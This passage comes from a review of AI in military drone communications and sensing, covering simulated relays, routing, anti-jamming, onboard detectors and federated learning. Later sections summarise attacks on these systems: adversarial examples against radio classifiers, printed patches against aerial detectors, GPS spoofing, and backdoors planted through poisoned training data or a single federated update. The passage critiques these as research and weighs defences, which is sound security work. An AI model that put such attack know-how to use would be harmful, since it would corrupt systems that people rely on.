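There are good reasons not to expect the same gain in the field. The drones observe their own position, their battery and the nearest vehicles, but nothing about the jammers. Since the jammers never move, the drones can learn that certain places are bad without learning to recognise jamming. If the jammers moved after training, the drones would have no direct way of noticing. The simulated area is also only 120 metres square, so two vehicles are never more than 170 metres apart and on open ground could usually communicate without a relay. All the results come from one training run with one random seed, so they don't show how much the gain would vary if the training were repeated.

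*Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) addresses part of this problem. Training began with fixed drone and jammer positions, then randomised the starting and target conditions, and the reward stayed high. The paper also used a more demanding baseline, a genetic algorithm, which searches for good positions by repeatedly varying and combining candidate solutions. The learned method matched or beat the genetic algorithm with much less computation, but it achieved this best result under a rule that allowed the drones to collide. Under a stricter rule, the drones finished without collisions and kept communication stable.

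### Choosing routes

Routing means choosing which drones pass a message along. *A Review of AI-enabled Routing Protocols for UAV Networks* (Rovira-Sugranes, Razi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why prediction could help. Drone 1 has a message for drone 5, and the best route when it sends the message is 1-2-3-5. But the message has to wait in drone 2's queue, and by the time it leaves, the drones have moved and 1-2-4-5 is better. A conventional method that fixed the route at the start would miss the better route. According to the same review, AI adds negligible value in simple scenarios, especially when there is little training data.

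Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic-Adaptive Per-Hop Multipath Routing in Multi-Hop UAV Networks*, let each drone split its traffic among up to six neighbours that are closer to the ground station than it is. They simulated 35 drones over an area 1.2 kilometres square, with no jammer. The drones have clear paths to one another and interfere only when they share a channel, but obstacles may block their links to the ground station.

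The learned method outperformed four rule-based baselines. One sent all traffic to a single neighbour, one split it equally, one split it by available capacity, and one adapted an existing protocol that maintains several complete routes. Averaged over 50 runs, the learned method delivered 96.40% of packets on time and lost 0.48%.

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of their system to see what each contributed. When they removed the critic's network-wide information, on-time delivery fell only to 95.91%. Another simplified version delivered 96.70% of packets on time, slightly more than the full system, but lost 1.78%, almost four times the full system's share. The more complex learning components therefore mainly reduced packet loss.

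These numbers apply to generous conditions. Deadlines ranged from 8 to 14 seconds, while Al-Kamali and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as a military requirement. The drones had 64 channels of 5 megahertz each. The total, 320 megahertz, is more than five times the width of the band in which the Army's SINCGARS radio hops. The drones also had to exchange positions, queue lengths and interference estimates with their neighbours, and a jammer could disrupt that exchange as well as the traffic itself.

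Learned routing does not always outperform hand-written rules, even in simulation. *JUDOR* (2026) studied networks in which drones store messages until they meet a suitable neighbour. Among the methods that controlled only routing, PRoPHET, a hand-written rule based on which drones have met before, performed best at delivering messages. Two methods using Q-learning tables did worse, partly because the software periodically reset their tables while new messages kept arriving. Each of these results came from a single run.

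In *A Parameter-Specific Retrieval and Knowledge-Guided Reasoning Framework for LLM-Based GPSR Optimization* (2026), a language model adjusted the settings of a conventional routing protocol for 200 simulated drones. Reinforcement learning, one of the baselines, was limited by its need for repeated interaction before settling on a policy. Very small language models did not reason well enough to help. A model with 7 billion parameters improved routing only slightly more than one with 3 billion and took substantially longer to respond.

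### Avoiding jamming

Drones can also avoid jamming without moving, by changing channel or power. Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues (2025) simulated this with US Army funding in *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used groups of five and ten transmitter-receiver pairs, which could stand for drones or any other radios. A single jammer listens to one channel at a time. If the total power there exceeds a threshold, it jams, then stays or moves to the next channel with fixed probabilities. The threshold switches between a high and a low value.

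The first version of the model has no random fading, and at most one pair can usefully transmit on each channel, so the best achievable result can be worked out by hand. With ten pairs and four channels, three pairs should transmit at full power on the free channels, a fourth should use the jammer's channel but stay just below its threshold, and the other six should stay silent. The learned method came close to the optimum when there were plenty of channels, but fell further behind with only four.

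The second version adds Rayleigh fading, a standard model of how a signal's strength varies randomly when it arrives by many reflected paths. It also lets distant pairs share a channel, and it compares the learned method with two simple rules. The first rule favours channels that have worked well before but occasionally tries others, and the second leaves a channel when interference rises. With ten pairs on four channels, the learned method's reward, based mainly on throughput, was over 50% higher than either rule's.

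Part of that gain probably comes from less interference among friendly radios and has little to do with the enemy. The margin widened when the number of pairs rose from five to ten, although there was still only one jammer and four channels. Ten pairs on four channels interfere heavily with each other, and neither rule coordinates them. Abolhassani and colleagues also report less successful jamming, but a fairer baseline would have shared the channels sensibly among friendly radios.

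After training, the radios needed only local measurements. They can also keep learning by sending experience to a central server and receiving updated software. More frequent updates help most when channels are scarce, but the radios also have the least capacity to spare for updates then.

In a smaller study from Kyiv, *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk (2026) simulated a more adaptive jammer. It attacks one drone link with 16 channels and Rayleigh fading, and is 0.5 to 1.2 times as strong as the signal. The jammer counts how often the drone moves from each channel to each other channel and predicts its next move from these counts. The drone learned to choose all channels about equally often, in no predictable order. A jammer that can cover one channel at a time would then hit the right one about once in 16 attempts.

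This defence is sound, but it is unclear whether it needed AI, since a random-number generator produces the same behaviour without training. Grekhov and colleagues argue that even truly random hopping is vulnerable to a learning jammer, which is hard to reconcile with their own drone's solution. They also gave the drone a small bonus for using a variety of channels, which pushed it towards that solution. In a real radio system, the receiver must switch to the same channel as the transmitter, so the two normally share a secret sequence. The result on error correction may be more practical, as the ability to repair just one or two errors significantly reduced packet loss.

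### Do the simulated jammers adapt?

Zhao and colleagues' simulation has no jammer, and the jammers in Nguyen and colleagues' model never change. The jammer in Abolhassani and colleagues' model responds to the radios, but its rule stays the same however often the radios beat it. Only the Kyiv jammer updates its predictions from experience, and its memory holds only one hop at a time.

Other studies simulate enemies that adapt. Grekhov and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the jammer and the drones both adjust their channels and power. It models the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which the jammer moves first and the drones respond. Drones that learned together reportedly did 23.3% better than drones that learned separately. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025), a survey of the field, cites several other studies with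 intelligent jammers or Stackelberg games.

The modellers have reasons for starting with simple simulations. Abolhassani and colleagues wanted a case with a known best answer so that they could tell whether their method had learned well or had only beaten weak competitors. They left attacks by several jammers and jammers that learn to future work. Nguyen and colleagues chose a channel without random fading so that they could study the drones' strategy separately from the randomness of radio signals. They note that this simplification is common in network studies.

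These are reasonable first steps, but a result against a simple jammer should not count as evidence of performance against a sophisticated one. Even the game models allow the enemy only a few moves. In a model where the jammer can change only its channel and power, the enemy cannot fly it closer, bring in a second jammer or direct artillery at the relay.

### Drones that carry reflecting surfaces

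Other simulations replace the relay's radio with a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel of many small elements that can each shift the timing of the radio wave they reflect. With the right shifts, the reflections arrive at the receiver in step and reinforce one another. Changing the shifts redirects the beam without moving the drone.

The panel does not decode or amplify anything, so it uses little power and adds almost no delay. It can also reflect signals in both directions at once, whereas an ordinary relay's transmissions might drown out its own reception. The main difficulty is a weak signal, because the wave spreads out on its way to the panel and again on its way to the receiver, with no boost in between. A larger panel helps: under ideal conditions, doubling the number of elements quadruples the power that reaches the receiver. But a small drone cannot carry a large panel,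 and the extra weight and drag shorten its flight.

Al-Kamali and colleagues cite one study which found that drones working with reflecting surfaces could be up to 145% more energy-efficient than amplify-and-forward relays. Another study they cite simulated a swarm of drones that each carry a reflecting panel and together act as a larger one. Optimising the drones' positions improved the swarm's performance by 20% to 500%. Such a wide range suggests that the benefit depends mostly on the scenario and on how bad the unoptimised positions were.

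According to the survey, swarms of this kind "remain conceptual and are far from a complete operational solution", and most evaluations of drones with reflecting surfaces use controlled or idealised conditions, often assuming perfect knowledge of the radio channel. That knowledge would be hard to maintain when gusts tilt the panel, particularly under jamming.

### A score for choosing a relay

Al-Kamali and colleagues also propose a way to use such findings to choose between a drone relay and a ground relay. Their mission-critical relay effectiveness score rates each relay on six features, such as how easily it can move and how well it withstands jamming. The planner gives each feature a weight for the mission, and the weights add up to 1. A relay's score is the sum of its six ratings, each multiplied by that feature's weight.

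The survey rates both relays from 0 to 1 on each feature.

| Feature | Drone relay | Ground relay | Weight in electronic warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Jamming resilience | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Deployment speed | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stealth and security | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Coverage and performance | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Autonomy and sustainability | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

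For electronic warfare, the drone scores 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.80, slightly above the ground relay's 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.78. If the planner raises the weight on jamming resilience from 0.40 to 0.46 and trims the other three weights slightly, the same two relays switch places, with the ground relay at 0.809 and the drone at 0.790.

The survey treats differences of 0.03 or less as a tie, which covers both results. In a tie, the planner must judge whether the mission needs mobility, rapid deployment or temporary support, and choose the drone if it does or the ground relay if it does not.

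Subtracting one score from the other shows what drives the answer. The drone's lead is

w_M + w_D + 0.2 × w_C − 0.25 × w_J − 0.3 × w_A

Stealth does not affect the choice between the two relays, because both have the same stealth rating. Giving stealth the most weight only reduces the influence of the other features. A point of weight on mobility or deployment speed affects the comparison four times as much as a point on jamming resilience. The ratings therefore favour drones in any mission that gives much weight to movement or speed, even before the planner considers a particular enemy.

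The ratings are judgements based on the literature and military doctrine, not measurements. For example, the survey supports the drone's full mark for coverage with a study that found coverage gains of up to 47% in a non-military setting. The survey's sensitivity tests also contain arithmetic errors. In one search-and-rescue variant, the drone is rated 1.00 on every feature with any weight, so its total must be 1.00, but the survey prints 0.975. These errors do not change which relay scores highest. The score is useful for making a planner's priorities explicit, but it cannot show that a drone relay would survive jamming.

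### The gap between simulation and the field

Al-Kamali and colleagues criticize the research they draw on for assuming civilian settings without interference. They also object that studies of flight paths tend to treat threats as static obstacles and to rely on training done in advance. They call for drones that keep learning during a mission, though the slow correction in the Q-learning example suggests this could be difficult against an enemy who changes tactics quickly.

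Monzon Baeza, Parada and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-Driven Tactical Communications and Networking for Defense* that earlier papers on military AI "frequently lack real-world validation" and rely heavily on theoretical models. The journal version, *AI Integration in Tactical Communication Systems and Networks* (2025), describes a disconnect between academic models and deployed defence systems. This criticism is aimed more at broad reviews of AI in defence than at individual network simulations. The journal version supports the general concern but does not test the anti-jamming studies, because it explicitly excludes radio tasks such as optimising links and identifying interference.

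Monzon Baeza and colleagues also explain why the military cannot skip simulation. A civilian company can often release a product and improve it after failures, but a failure in a military system can kill people or escalate a conflict. Simulators let researchers find many of those failures before the system is used.

Researchers could learn more from their existing simulators by training drones against one type of jammer and testing them against another, repeating the training with different random seeds, and removing relays partway through a run. They could also compare learned methods with strong conventional ones, such as random hopping combined with error correction. A method that failed these tests would be a poor candidate for an expensive field trial, and even one that passed would need to cope with effects that the simulators leave out, such as an airframe blocking its own antenna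 in a turn.

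## Laboratory experiments on computing aboard drones and on deceiving it

A drone's computer is small and shares a battery with the propellers, limits that designers can leave out of a simulation. Some laboratory experiments measure how much such a computer can do, and others measure how easily an enemy could mislead its software.

### Why a drone processes its own video

Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 gigabits a second (1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 24 bits × 30). Compression can reduce this to roughly 5 megabits a second. A 100-byte detection report sent once a second takes 800 bits a second, about 1/6,000 of the compressed video's rate.

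Relaying makes this difference more important. In the earlier example, a 12-megabit link carried only 4 megabits a second over three hops. That is too little for one such video stream but enough for 5,000 reports a second, ignoring overheads. A drone that analyses its own video is also harder to find because it transmits less. It can keep following a vehicle when the link fails.

A drone or ground sensor can also compress its data and send it to another computer for analysis. *SPAR* (2025) describes an outdoor test of this approach with a network of sensors that identified and located passing vehicles. Compression cut the data each sensor sent per sample from 336 to 17.5 kilobytes, and accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points. On a 250-kilobit Zigbee link, sending a sample would take about half a second instead of 11 seconds. The receiving computer would also have some evidence to check,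 which a 100-byte report does not provide.

### Shrinking a model to fit

An image-recognition model multiplies a picture's pixels by millions of stored numbers, called parameters. Engineers can shrink the model by removing parameters or storing them less precisely, and they can train a small model to imitate a larger one.

Mean average precision (mAP) is a measure of a detector's accuracy. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision combines the two across all confidence thresholds for one type of object, and mAP is the average over all types, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Because mAP combines precision and recall, a score of 46 does not mean that the detector finds 46% of vehicles.

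Removing parameters is called pruning. *A Novel Compression Framework for YOLOv8* (2025) applied it to a detector from YOLO, a widely used family of fast models. Each layer of the detector has many channels, which respond to different visual features. During training, the researchers multiplied each channel's output by a scaling factor and applied a penalty that pushed the factors of less useful channels towards zero. They then removed the half of each layer's channels with the smallest factors.

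Halving the channels cut the model from 25.9 million parameters to 6.8 million. The reduction is almost three quarters because a layer's parameters connect each incoming channel to each outgoing one, so halving both leaves a quarter of the connections. On VisDrone, a collection of drone images from 14 Chinese cities, average precision fell from 28.3 to 26.6 under a strict rule for how closely boxes must match. Distillation, which trains the small model to reproduce a larger model's internal responses, recovered only 0.2 points. Precision fell more for small objects than on average. The pruned model processed 44 frames a second instead of 17, but on a desktop graphics card that a small drone could not power.

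Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory to a quarter but leaves only 256 possible values, so the software must set the range they cover. If the range is too narrow, large numbers are cut off, and if it is too wide, small differences disappear.

*Moving Like a Human* (2026) reports how the choice of 8-bit number ranges affected a person detector for very low-power drone hardware. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector scored 0.702 with full-precision numbers and 0.694 with well-chosen 8-bit ranges. With ranges chosen by the software library's default method, it scored 0.361, and the user got no warning. A detector could lose nearly half its accuracy this way if a unit installed an update without retesting it.

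The loss also depends on the size of the objects the model has to detect. *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (2026) found that quantisation reduced accuracy much more on VisDrone than on ordinary photographs, with the largest drop for small objects. Retraining the model to tolerate the rounding recovered a significant part of the loss, but less for small objects. This is a problem for a military drone because flying higher keeps it safer but makes vehicles look smaller in the picture.

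### Accuracy, delay and power

*A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) includes a test of three sizes of the YOLO11 detector on a Jetson Orin NX, a compact computer for robots and drones. The researchers ran each model under several power limits.

| Model size | mAP on VisDrone | Time per frame at 10 W | Time per frame at 40 W | Energy per frame at 10 W |
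|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 37.6 | 22.9 ms | 10.7 ms | 0.23 J |
| Small | 41.6 | 40.8 ms | 15.9 ms | 0.41 J |
| Medium | 46.3 | 86.6 ms | 33.9 ms | 0.87 J |

At 10 watts, the medium model takes 86.6 milliseconds per frame, almost four times as long as the nano model, and scores about nine points higher. That processing time would use up most of the 100-millisecond military benchmark that Al-Kamali and colleagues give, before the radio had sent anything.

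The researchers estimated the energy used per frame by dividing the power limit by the number of frames per second, which assumes that the computer always draws the maximum. Raising the limit from 10 to 25 watts made the nano model only 13% faster, so by this calculation its energy per frame more than doubled. If the computer drew less than 25 watts, the real increase was smaller.

*LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) measured its detector running at 24.3 frames a second on the smaller Jetson Orin Nano and drawing at most 11.4 watts. The benchmark was 1,000 runs after a short warm-up, which takes less than a minute at that speed, so it shows little about how the computer would perform after half an hour in a sealed case in summer. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of AI on robots, concludes that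 compressing models often improves average performance more than the worst case. The serious failures it lists include overheating, missed deadlines and programs competing for memory.

How much a 10-watt computer shortens a flight depends on the drone. A drone that draws 150 watts in flight and stays up for 30 minutes would fly for about 28 minutes with a 10-watt computer and about 24 with a 40-watt one, ignoring the computer's weight. Much smaller drones need different electronics. *Flight Dynamics to Sensing Modalities* (2025) measured 121 milliwatts for all the electronics on a tiny drone whose propellers used about 3,000 milliwatts. Fitting the neural network within that power limit reduced its accuracy by 11%, to 86%.

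Accuracy scores also depend heavily on the test pictures. The medium YOLO11 model scored 46.3 on VisDrone but 95.1 on top-down photographs of Cypriot roads, where it had to distinguish only cars, buses and trucks. Within VisDrone, it scored 83.0 for cars and 21.7 for tricycles with awnings. The traffic-monitoring review notes that most collections of drone images were taken in good weather. None of these scores measures how well a detector would find a camouflaged vehicle under trees.

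### The alliance's work on small sensing models

IoBT REIGN, the US Army's research alliance, has worked on sensors that detect vehicles by their sound and the ground vibrations they cause. These sensors work in darkness and fog, but the same vehicle sounds different on gravel and asphalt, or in the wind, so a model trained in one place may fail in another. An army would rarely have time to record and label thousands of examples at each new site.

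In *VibroFM*, a 2024 conference paper, Kimura, Li and colleagues tried to reduce the need for labels. They first trained a model on about 21 hours of unlabelled sound and vibration recordings to give similar internal descriptions to altered versions of the same recording and different ones to unrelated recordings. They then left almost all of the model unchanged and trained only a small final layer on labelled examples from a new outdoor site, where four types of vehicle, two of them robots, drove past four sensors.

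With all the labelled training data, a conventional model of the same kind was slightly more accurate than the pre-trained one, at 98.4% against 95.3%. With only 1% of the labels, about 100 two-second recordings, the conventional model fell to 36.6% while the pre-trained one reached 83.1%. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, classified each two-second recording in less than 0.2 seconds. Training only the final layer needed far less memory, so a sensor could adapt on site without sending its recordings elsewhere.

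Resilience in this experiment means coping with a new location and little labelled data. Nobody tried to deceive the sensors, and the labelled training and test recordings came from the same two-day deployment. Kimura and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal and ask for more tests.

*The Methodological Pitfall of Dataset-Driven Research on Deep Learning* (Wang, Kara and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same alliance, compared a neural network with a traditional method that used features chosen by experts. The neural network did better on the test data, which the researchers had properly separated from the training data, but then failed in deployment. This is a strong reason to treat good scores on recorded data, including the detector scores above, as preliminary.

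### Federated learning and the drone that drops out

A sensor that learns on site improves only its own model. Federated learning lets many devices improve a shared one without sending their raw data. A server sends the current model to the drones, each drone trains its copy on its own data, and the server combines the results. In the standard method, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2016, the new value of each parameter is

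w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

where w₁ is the value the first drone arrived at, n₁ is the number of examples it trained on, and k is the number of drones.

Suppose three drones have 100, 300 and 600 pictures and calculate values of 2, 3 and 4 for one parameter. The new shared value is (200 + 900 + 2,400) ÷ 1,000 = 3.5. If a jammer cuts off the third drone, the server can still average the other two values, but the result is 2.75.

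An isolated drone can keep flying with its last model and training on its own pictures. When it reconnects, its update is based on an outdated version of the shared model, so the server needs a rule for how much weight to give it. Jamming can also bias the shared model, because the drones nearest the enemy are the most likely to drop out, and the model then gets fewer updates from the areas where the army most needs it to work.

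The updates are also large. The nano detector has 2.6 million parameters, which take up about 10 megabytes at full precision. One drone would need about 21 seconds to send its update over the 4-megabit relay chain, and ten drones sharing that chain would need about three and a half minutes per round. Updating only the last layer, as in the vibration experiment, would make the updates much smaller. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* still lists learning across a fleet with limited connectivity as future work.

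Keeping raw data on the drone does not keep it completely private. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training pictures from a model's updates. An army would therefore need to encrypt these updates as carefully as its photographs.

### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model give the wrong answer. If f is the model, x the original input and δ the change, then

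f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. An attacker may also want one specific wrong answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, define the attack in this way, as a search for the smallest change that produces the chosen answer.

Small changes to the input can deceive a model because their effects add up. Suppose a simplified classifier receives 2,048 numbers, multiplies each by 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. Changing every number by 0.01, with each change chosen to push the total the same way, moves the total by about 2. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by about 0.05, because most of the changes cancel out. A model that is robust to noise may therefore still be easy to deceive.

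To find the worst direction, an attacker needs information about the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs or has to practise on a substitute model. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) describes white-box methods for radio signals, ranging from one quick calculation to a longer search for the smallest effective change.

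### Deceiving radio classifiers

A drone can use a neural network to recognise a radio signal's modulation, the way the signal carries data. This helps an army work out who is transmitting and with what equipment. In 2018 Meysam Sadeghi and Erik Larsson showed that an attacker could mislead such a network with far less power than ordinary jamming would need.

Liu and colleagues tested two defences on a standard set of recordings with 24 types of modulation. The first, adversarial training, adds correctly labelled deceptive signals to the classifier's training data. The second, their own, uses another neural network to clean each signal before it reaches the classifier. This network learns only from clean signals, so its designers do not need to know which attack to expect.

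Against PGD, the white-box attack used for adversarial training, the denoiser kept accuracy between 37% and 42%, depending on the attack's strength. That was at least a fifth higher, in relative terms, than with adversarial training. The difference was larger for unfamiliar attacks. Under the strongest setting of DeepFool, another white-box attack, accuracy was 30% with adversarial training and 60% with the denoiser. A third attack, which builds up momentum as it searches, was harder to stop. At full strength it reduced the denoiser's accuracy to 23%, and at some strengths the denoiser's advantage over adversarial training was as small as 4%.

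The denoiser took 1.2 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with 14.7 for adversarial training. This comparison leaves out the time and power the drone needs to run the denoiser on every incoming signal. The denoiser also damages clean signals. At the chosen setting, the classifier got 70% of them right. A gentler setting raised this to 80% but reduced accuracy under the strongest PGD attack from 37% to 34%. The gentler setting would be better for a drone that meets deceptive signals only occasionally.

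A more serious concern is that the attacks, as Liu and colleagues define them, target the classifier and apparently take no account of the denoiser. An enemy who also knew about the denoiser could design a signal to get past both. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used this approach against published defences for image classifiers. Of the nine they examined, they broke six completely and one partly.

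Liu and colleagues also tested a black-box attack, which cut accuracy to between 43% and 66%. With the paper's settings, it needed about 1,500 queries to the classifier for each signal. An enemy could hardly make that many queries to a drone in flight, but could easily do so with a captured one.

In all these attacks, the researchers added the change digitally to recorded signals. An enemy on a battlefield would have to transmit it, and it would reach the drone by a different path from the original signal, with its own delay and distortion. The results are therefore better evidence of how fragile the classifier is than of how often a real attack would succeed.

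An enemy can also interfere before the drone takes off. In a backdoor attack, someone alters part of the training data so that the model works normally except when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026), altering 5% of the training data made the model give the attacker's chosen answer more than 92% of the time when a signal contained the trigger, across weak and strong signals. Accuracy on ordinary signals stayed about the same, so a routine acceptance test would not have revealed the backdoor.

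The attacker needs access to the training data for this, but not to the drone. Armies usually protect their data stores, but a classifier of enemy transmissions has to learn from recordings of the enemy, who can choose what to transmit.

### Printed patterns seen from the air

Researchers have tested attacks on cameras in the physical world more often. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) traces this work from early experiments, in which altered pictures still deceived a model after being printed and photographed, to printed patches that work on many pictures. Woo and Lee tested such patches in a white-box attack on YOLOv3, a model from 2018, which they used to detect vehicles from above.

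Woo and Lee first added the patches to pictures digitally. The detector's mAP fell from 56.2 without a patch to 6.0 with one on the vehicle's roof and 7.5 with patches on the ground around it. They attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns. However, a random pattern on the roof lowered mAP to 20.0, more than two thirds of the total drop, so much of the effect came from putting any patch there. Optimising the pattern mattered more for the detector's confidence, which fell by 73% with the optimised pattern and 29% with the random one.

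They then printed the patches, put them on and around real cars, and measured the detector's average confidence as a fraction of its confidence without a patch. In a side street, filmed from about the height of a ten-storey building, roof patches reduced confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Patches on the ground, which had worked best by this measure in digital tests, were less effective, reducing confidence to 43% in one test and 75% in another.

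The results from an actual drone, flying at 60 metres over a car park, were less consistent. Roof patches cut the detector's confidence to about 21% of its level for a bare car in one test in the shade, but only to 51% and 75% in tests in the sun. If the detector's confidence for a bare car is 0.95 and it reports anything above 0.5, a cut to 21% would hide the car and a cut to 75% would not. These percentages do not show what share of cars went undetected, and they do not separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the roof.

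Simulated bad weather reduced the detector's mAP from 56.2 to 34.2, even without a printed patch. An army that prepared only for such patches would still be vulnerable to detection failures caused by weather.

Pairing different sensors, as the alliance plans to do, would help against printed patterns, but the benefit depends on how the software combines the readings. Suppose a camera and a vibration sensor each detect 90% of vehicles, each raise a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes, and make their mistakes independently. If the software reports a vehicle when either sensor detects one, it finds 99% of vehicles, but false alarms rise to about 4%. An enemy then has to deceive both sensors to hide a vehicle, but only one to plant a decoy. If the software requires both sensors to agree, false alarms fall to 0.04% and decoys become harder to plant, but it finds only 81% of vehicles, and a patch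 that deceives the camera is enough to hide one. An army therefore has to decide whether missed vehicles or false alarms are worse, and the answer may differ between watching a road and approving a strike.

### False positions

In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin spoofed the satellite navigation of a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Their false GPS signals made the hovering drone register a climb, so its autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take over. The team needed to know the drone's location but didn't need access to its software. The attack relied on civilian GPS signals having a public format and no authentication. This test on one drone shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

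*AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking the position a drone gets from satellite navigation against its inertial sensors, which measure the drone's acceleration and rotation. The software predicts where the drone should be and raises an alarm if the satellite position differs by more than a set amount.

The check catches a sudden jump more easily than a slow drift. An accelerometer with a constant error b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the predicted position is wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 450 metres after five minutes. The software has to tolerate this error, so an enemy who shifts the false position gradually can stay within the tolerance. A camera that recognises landmarks would limit the drift,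 but it needs light, a clear view and computing power that the drone may already be using to detect vehicles.

Authentication makes navigation signals harder to forge. Military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals that an enemy cannot forge, and Galileo, the European system, began operational authentication of its civilian navigation messages in 2025. Neither fully prevents an enemy from recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them with a delay. A receiver using the Galileo method also cannot confirm a message immediately, because the key it needs arrives later.

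### What a test range leaves out

A test range can provide real weather and distance, but the experimenters usually control both the attack and the defense. Woo and Lee used three cars of their own and gave the attacker complete knowledge of the detector, which is a sensible way to find the worst case. A real enemy might not know which model a drone uses, and the army could quickly replace that model. Woo and Lee also cite work showing that differences between cameras can strongly affect whether a printed pattern succeeds.

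Tests at a range can also make an attack look too weak. An enemy can try many patterns over several months, keep those that seem to work and combine them with smoke, decoys and jamming. Safety also limits experiments with false navigation signals, which could mislead passing aircraft. Researchers therefore use closed areas, shielded rooms or cables between the transmitter and receiver, but none of these shows how a whole fleet would behave if its drones had conflicting position estimates. Volunteers at a range also cannot fully reproduce the judgement of a tired operator who has already seen a dozen false alarms that day.

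### Poisoned updates and captured drones

An enemy who captures a working drone may obtain its detector and communication keys. The detector lets them prepare white-box attacks against every other drone with the same model. The keys may let them send messages that the network accepts as genuine, including false updates in federated learning.

Ordinary averaging does not protect against this. Suppose ten drones with equal amounts of data each send a change to one parameter. Nine send values close to 1, and a captured drone sends −99. The average is about −9, so one drone has reversed the direction of learning. Peva Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that no fixed weighted average can withstand even one participant that can send arbitrary values.

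Subtler attacks leave the model working normally except on inputs the attacker targets. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in 2018 that a single participant could plant such a backdoor in a shared model by joining one round of training. The model immediately gave the attacker's chosen answer for 100% of the targeted inputs. Controlling one participant gave the attacker access to the current model, and the attack did not require the other participants' data. The experiments were digital, tested image recognition and word prediction, and did not involve drones.

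Robust averaging replaces the mean with a rule that extreme values can't dominate. One such rule is the median, which is still about 1 for the ten changes in the example. Another is a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. With a trusted server, the median can withstand false values from any number of drones short of half. Joint decisions made without signatures or a trusted server need more than two thirds of the drones to be honest. But a captured drone can still send values at the edge of the normal range in every round and slowly shift the model in the direction the attacker wants.

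Robust averaging also has a drawback even when no enemy is present. If nine drones fly over desert and one over forest, the forest drone's update may look extreme. The median largely ignores it, so the shared model stays poor at recognising vehicles under trees. The server cannot easily distinguish unusual experience from sabotage using the numbers alone. The problem is worse in a small fleet. In a fleet of ten, a single captured drone makes up 10% of the participants.

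Digital signatures stop outsiders from submitting updates or reports. A common type adds 64 bytes, so a 100-byte report takes 5.2 milliseconds to send instead of 3.2 on a 250-kilobit-per-second link. ML-DSA, a US standard meant to resist future quantum computers, has signatures of at least 2,420 bytes. With the shortest of these, the same report would take 81 milliseconds, most of the 100-millisecond benchmark. Drones could instead share a secret key and add a much shorter code to each message, but then one captured drone could expose the whole group's key.

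Signatures do not help against a captured drone that still holds a valid key. The army has to notice the capture and tell every other drone to reject that key. A jammer can delay this instruction, and a drone that has not received it will keep accepting messages from the captured one.

Intrusion detection is meant to detect such cases by looking for unusual behaviour. Khanfor and colleagues propose that the drone check its own instruments, a nearby edge computer compare data from several kinds of sensor, and the ground station look for patterns across the fleet. They warn that a drone has little computing power to spare and that normal movement on patrol can trigger false alarms.

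Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a drone receives 36,000 messages an hour, ten of them false. A detector that catches 99% of false messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine ones would raise about 46 alarms, of which about ten would be real. If the drone cut its link at every alarm, most of its disconnections would be mistakes. Asking neighbouring drones to confirm each alarm would reduce these mistakes, but it would add traffic and let a captured neighbour influence the result.

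## Field trials of tactical 5G and of drone swarms

Laboratory experiments usually test one part of a network at a time, such as a detector or a radio classifier. Field trials test the parts together outdoors, where equipment from different companies has to work together. NATO members have held many such trials since 2024, often with tactical 5G. Published measurements from these trials are much rarer than announcements, especially measurements taken under jamming.

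### How a drone joins a tactical 5G network

The core of a 5G network is the software that admits devices and directs their traffic. It can run on a computer small enough to fit in a vehicle, and the base station connects devices to it by radio.

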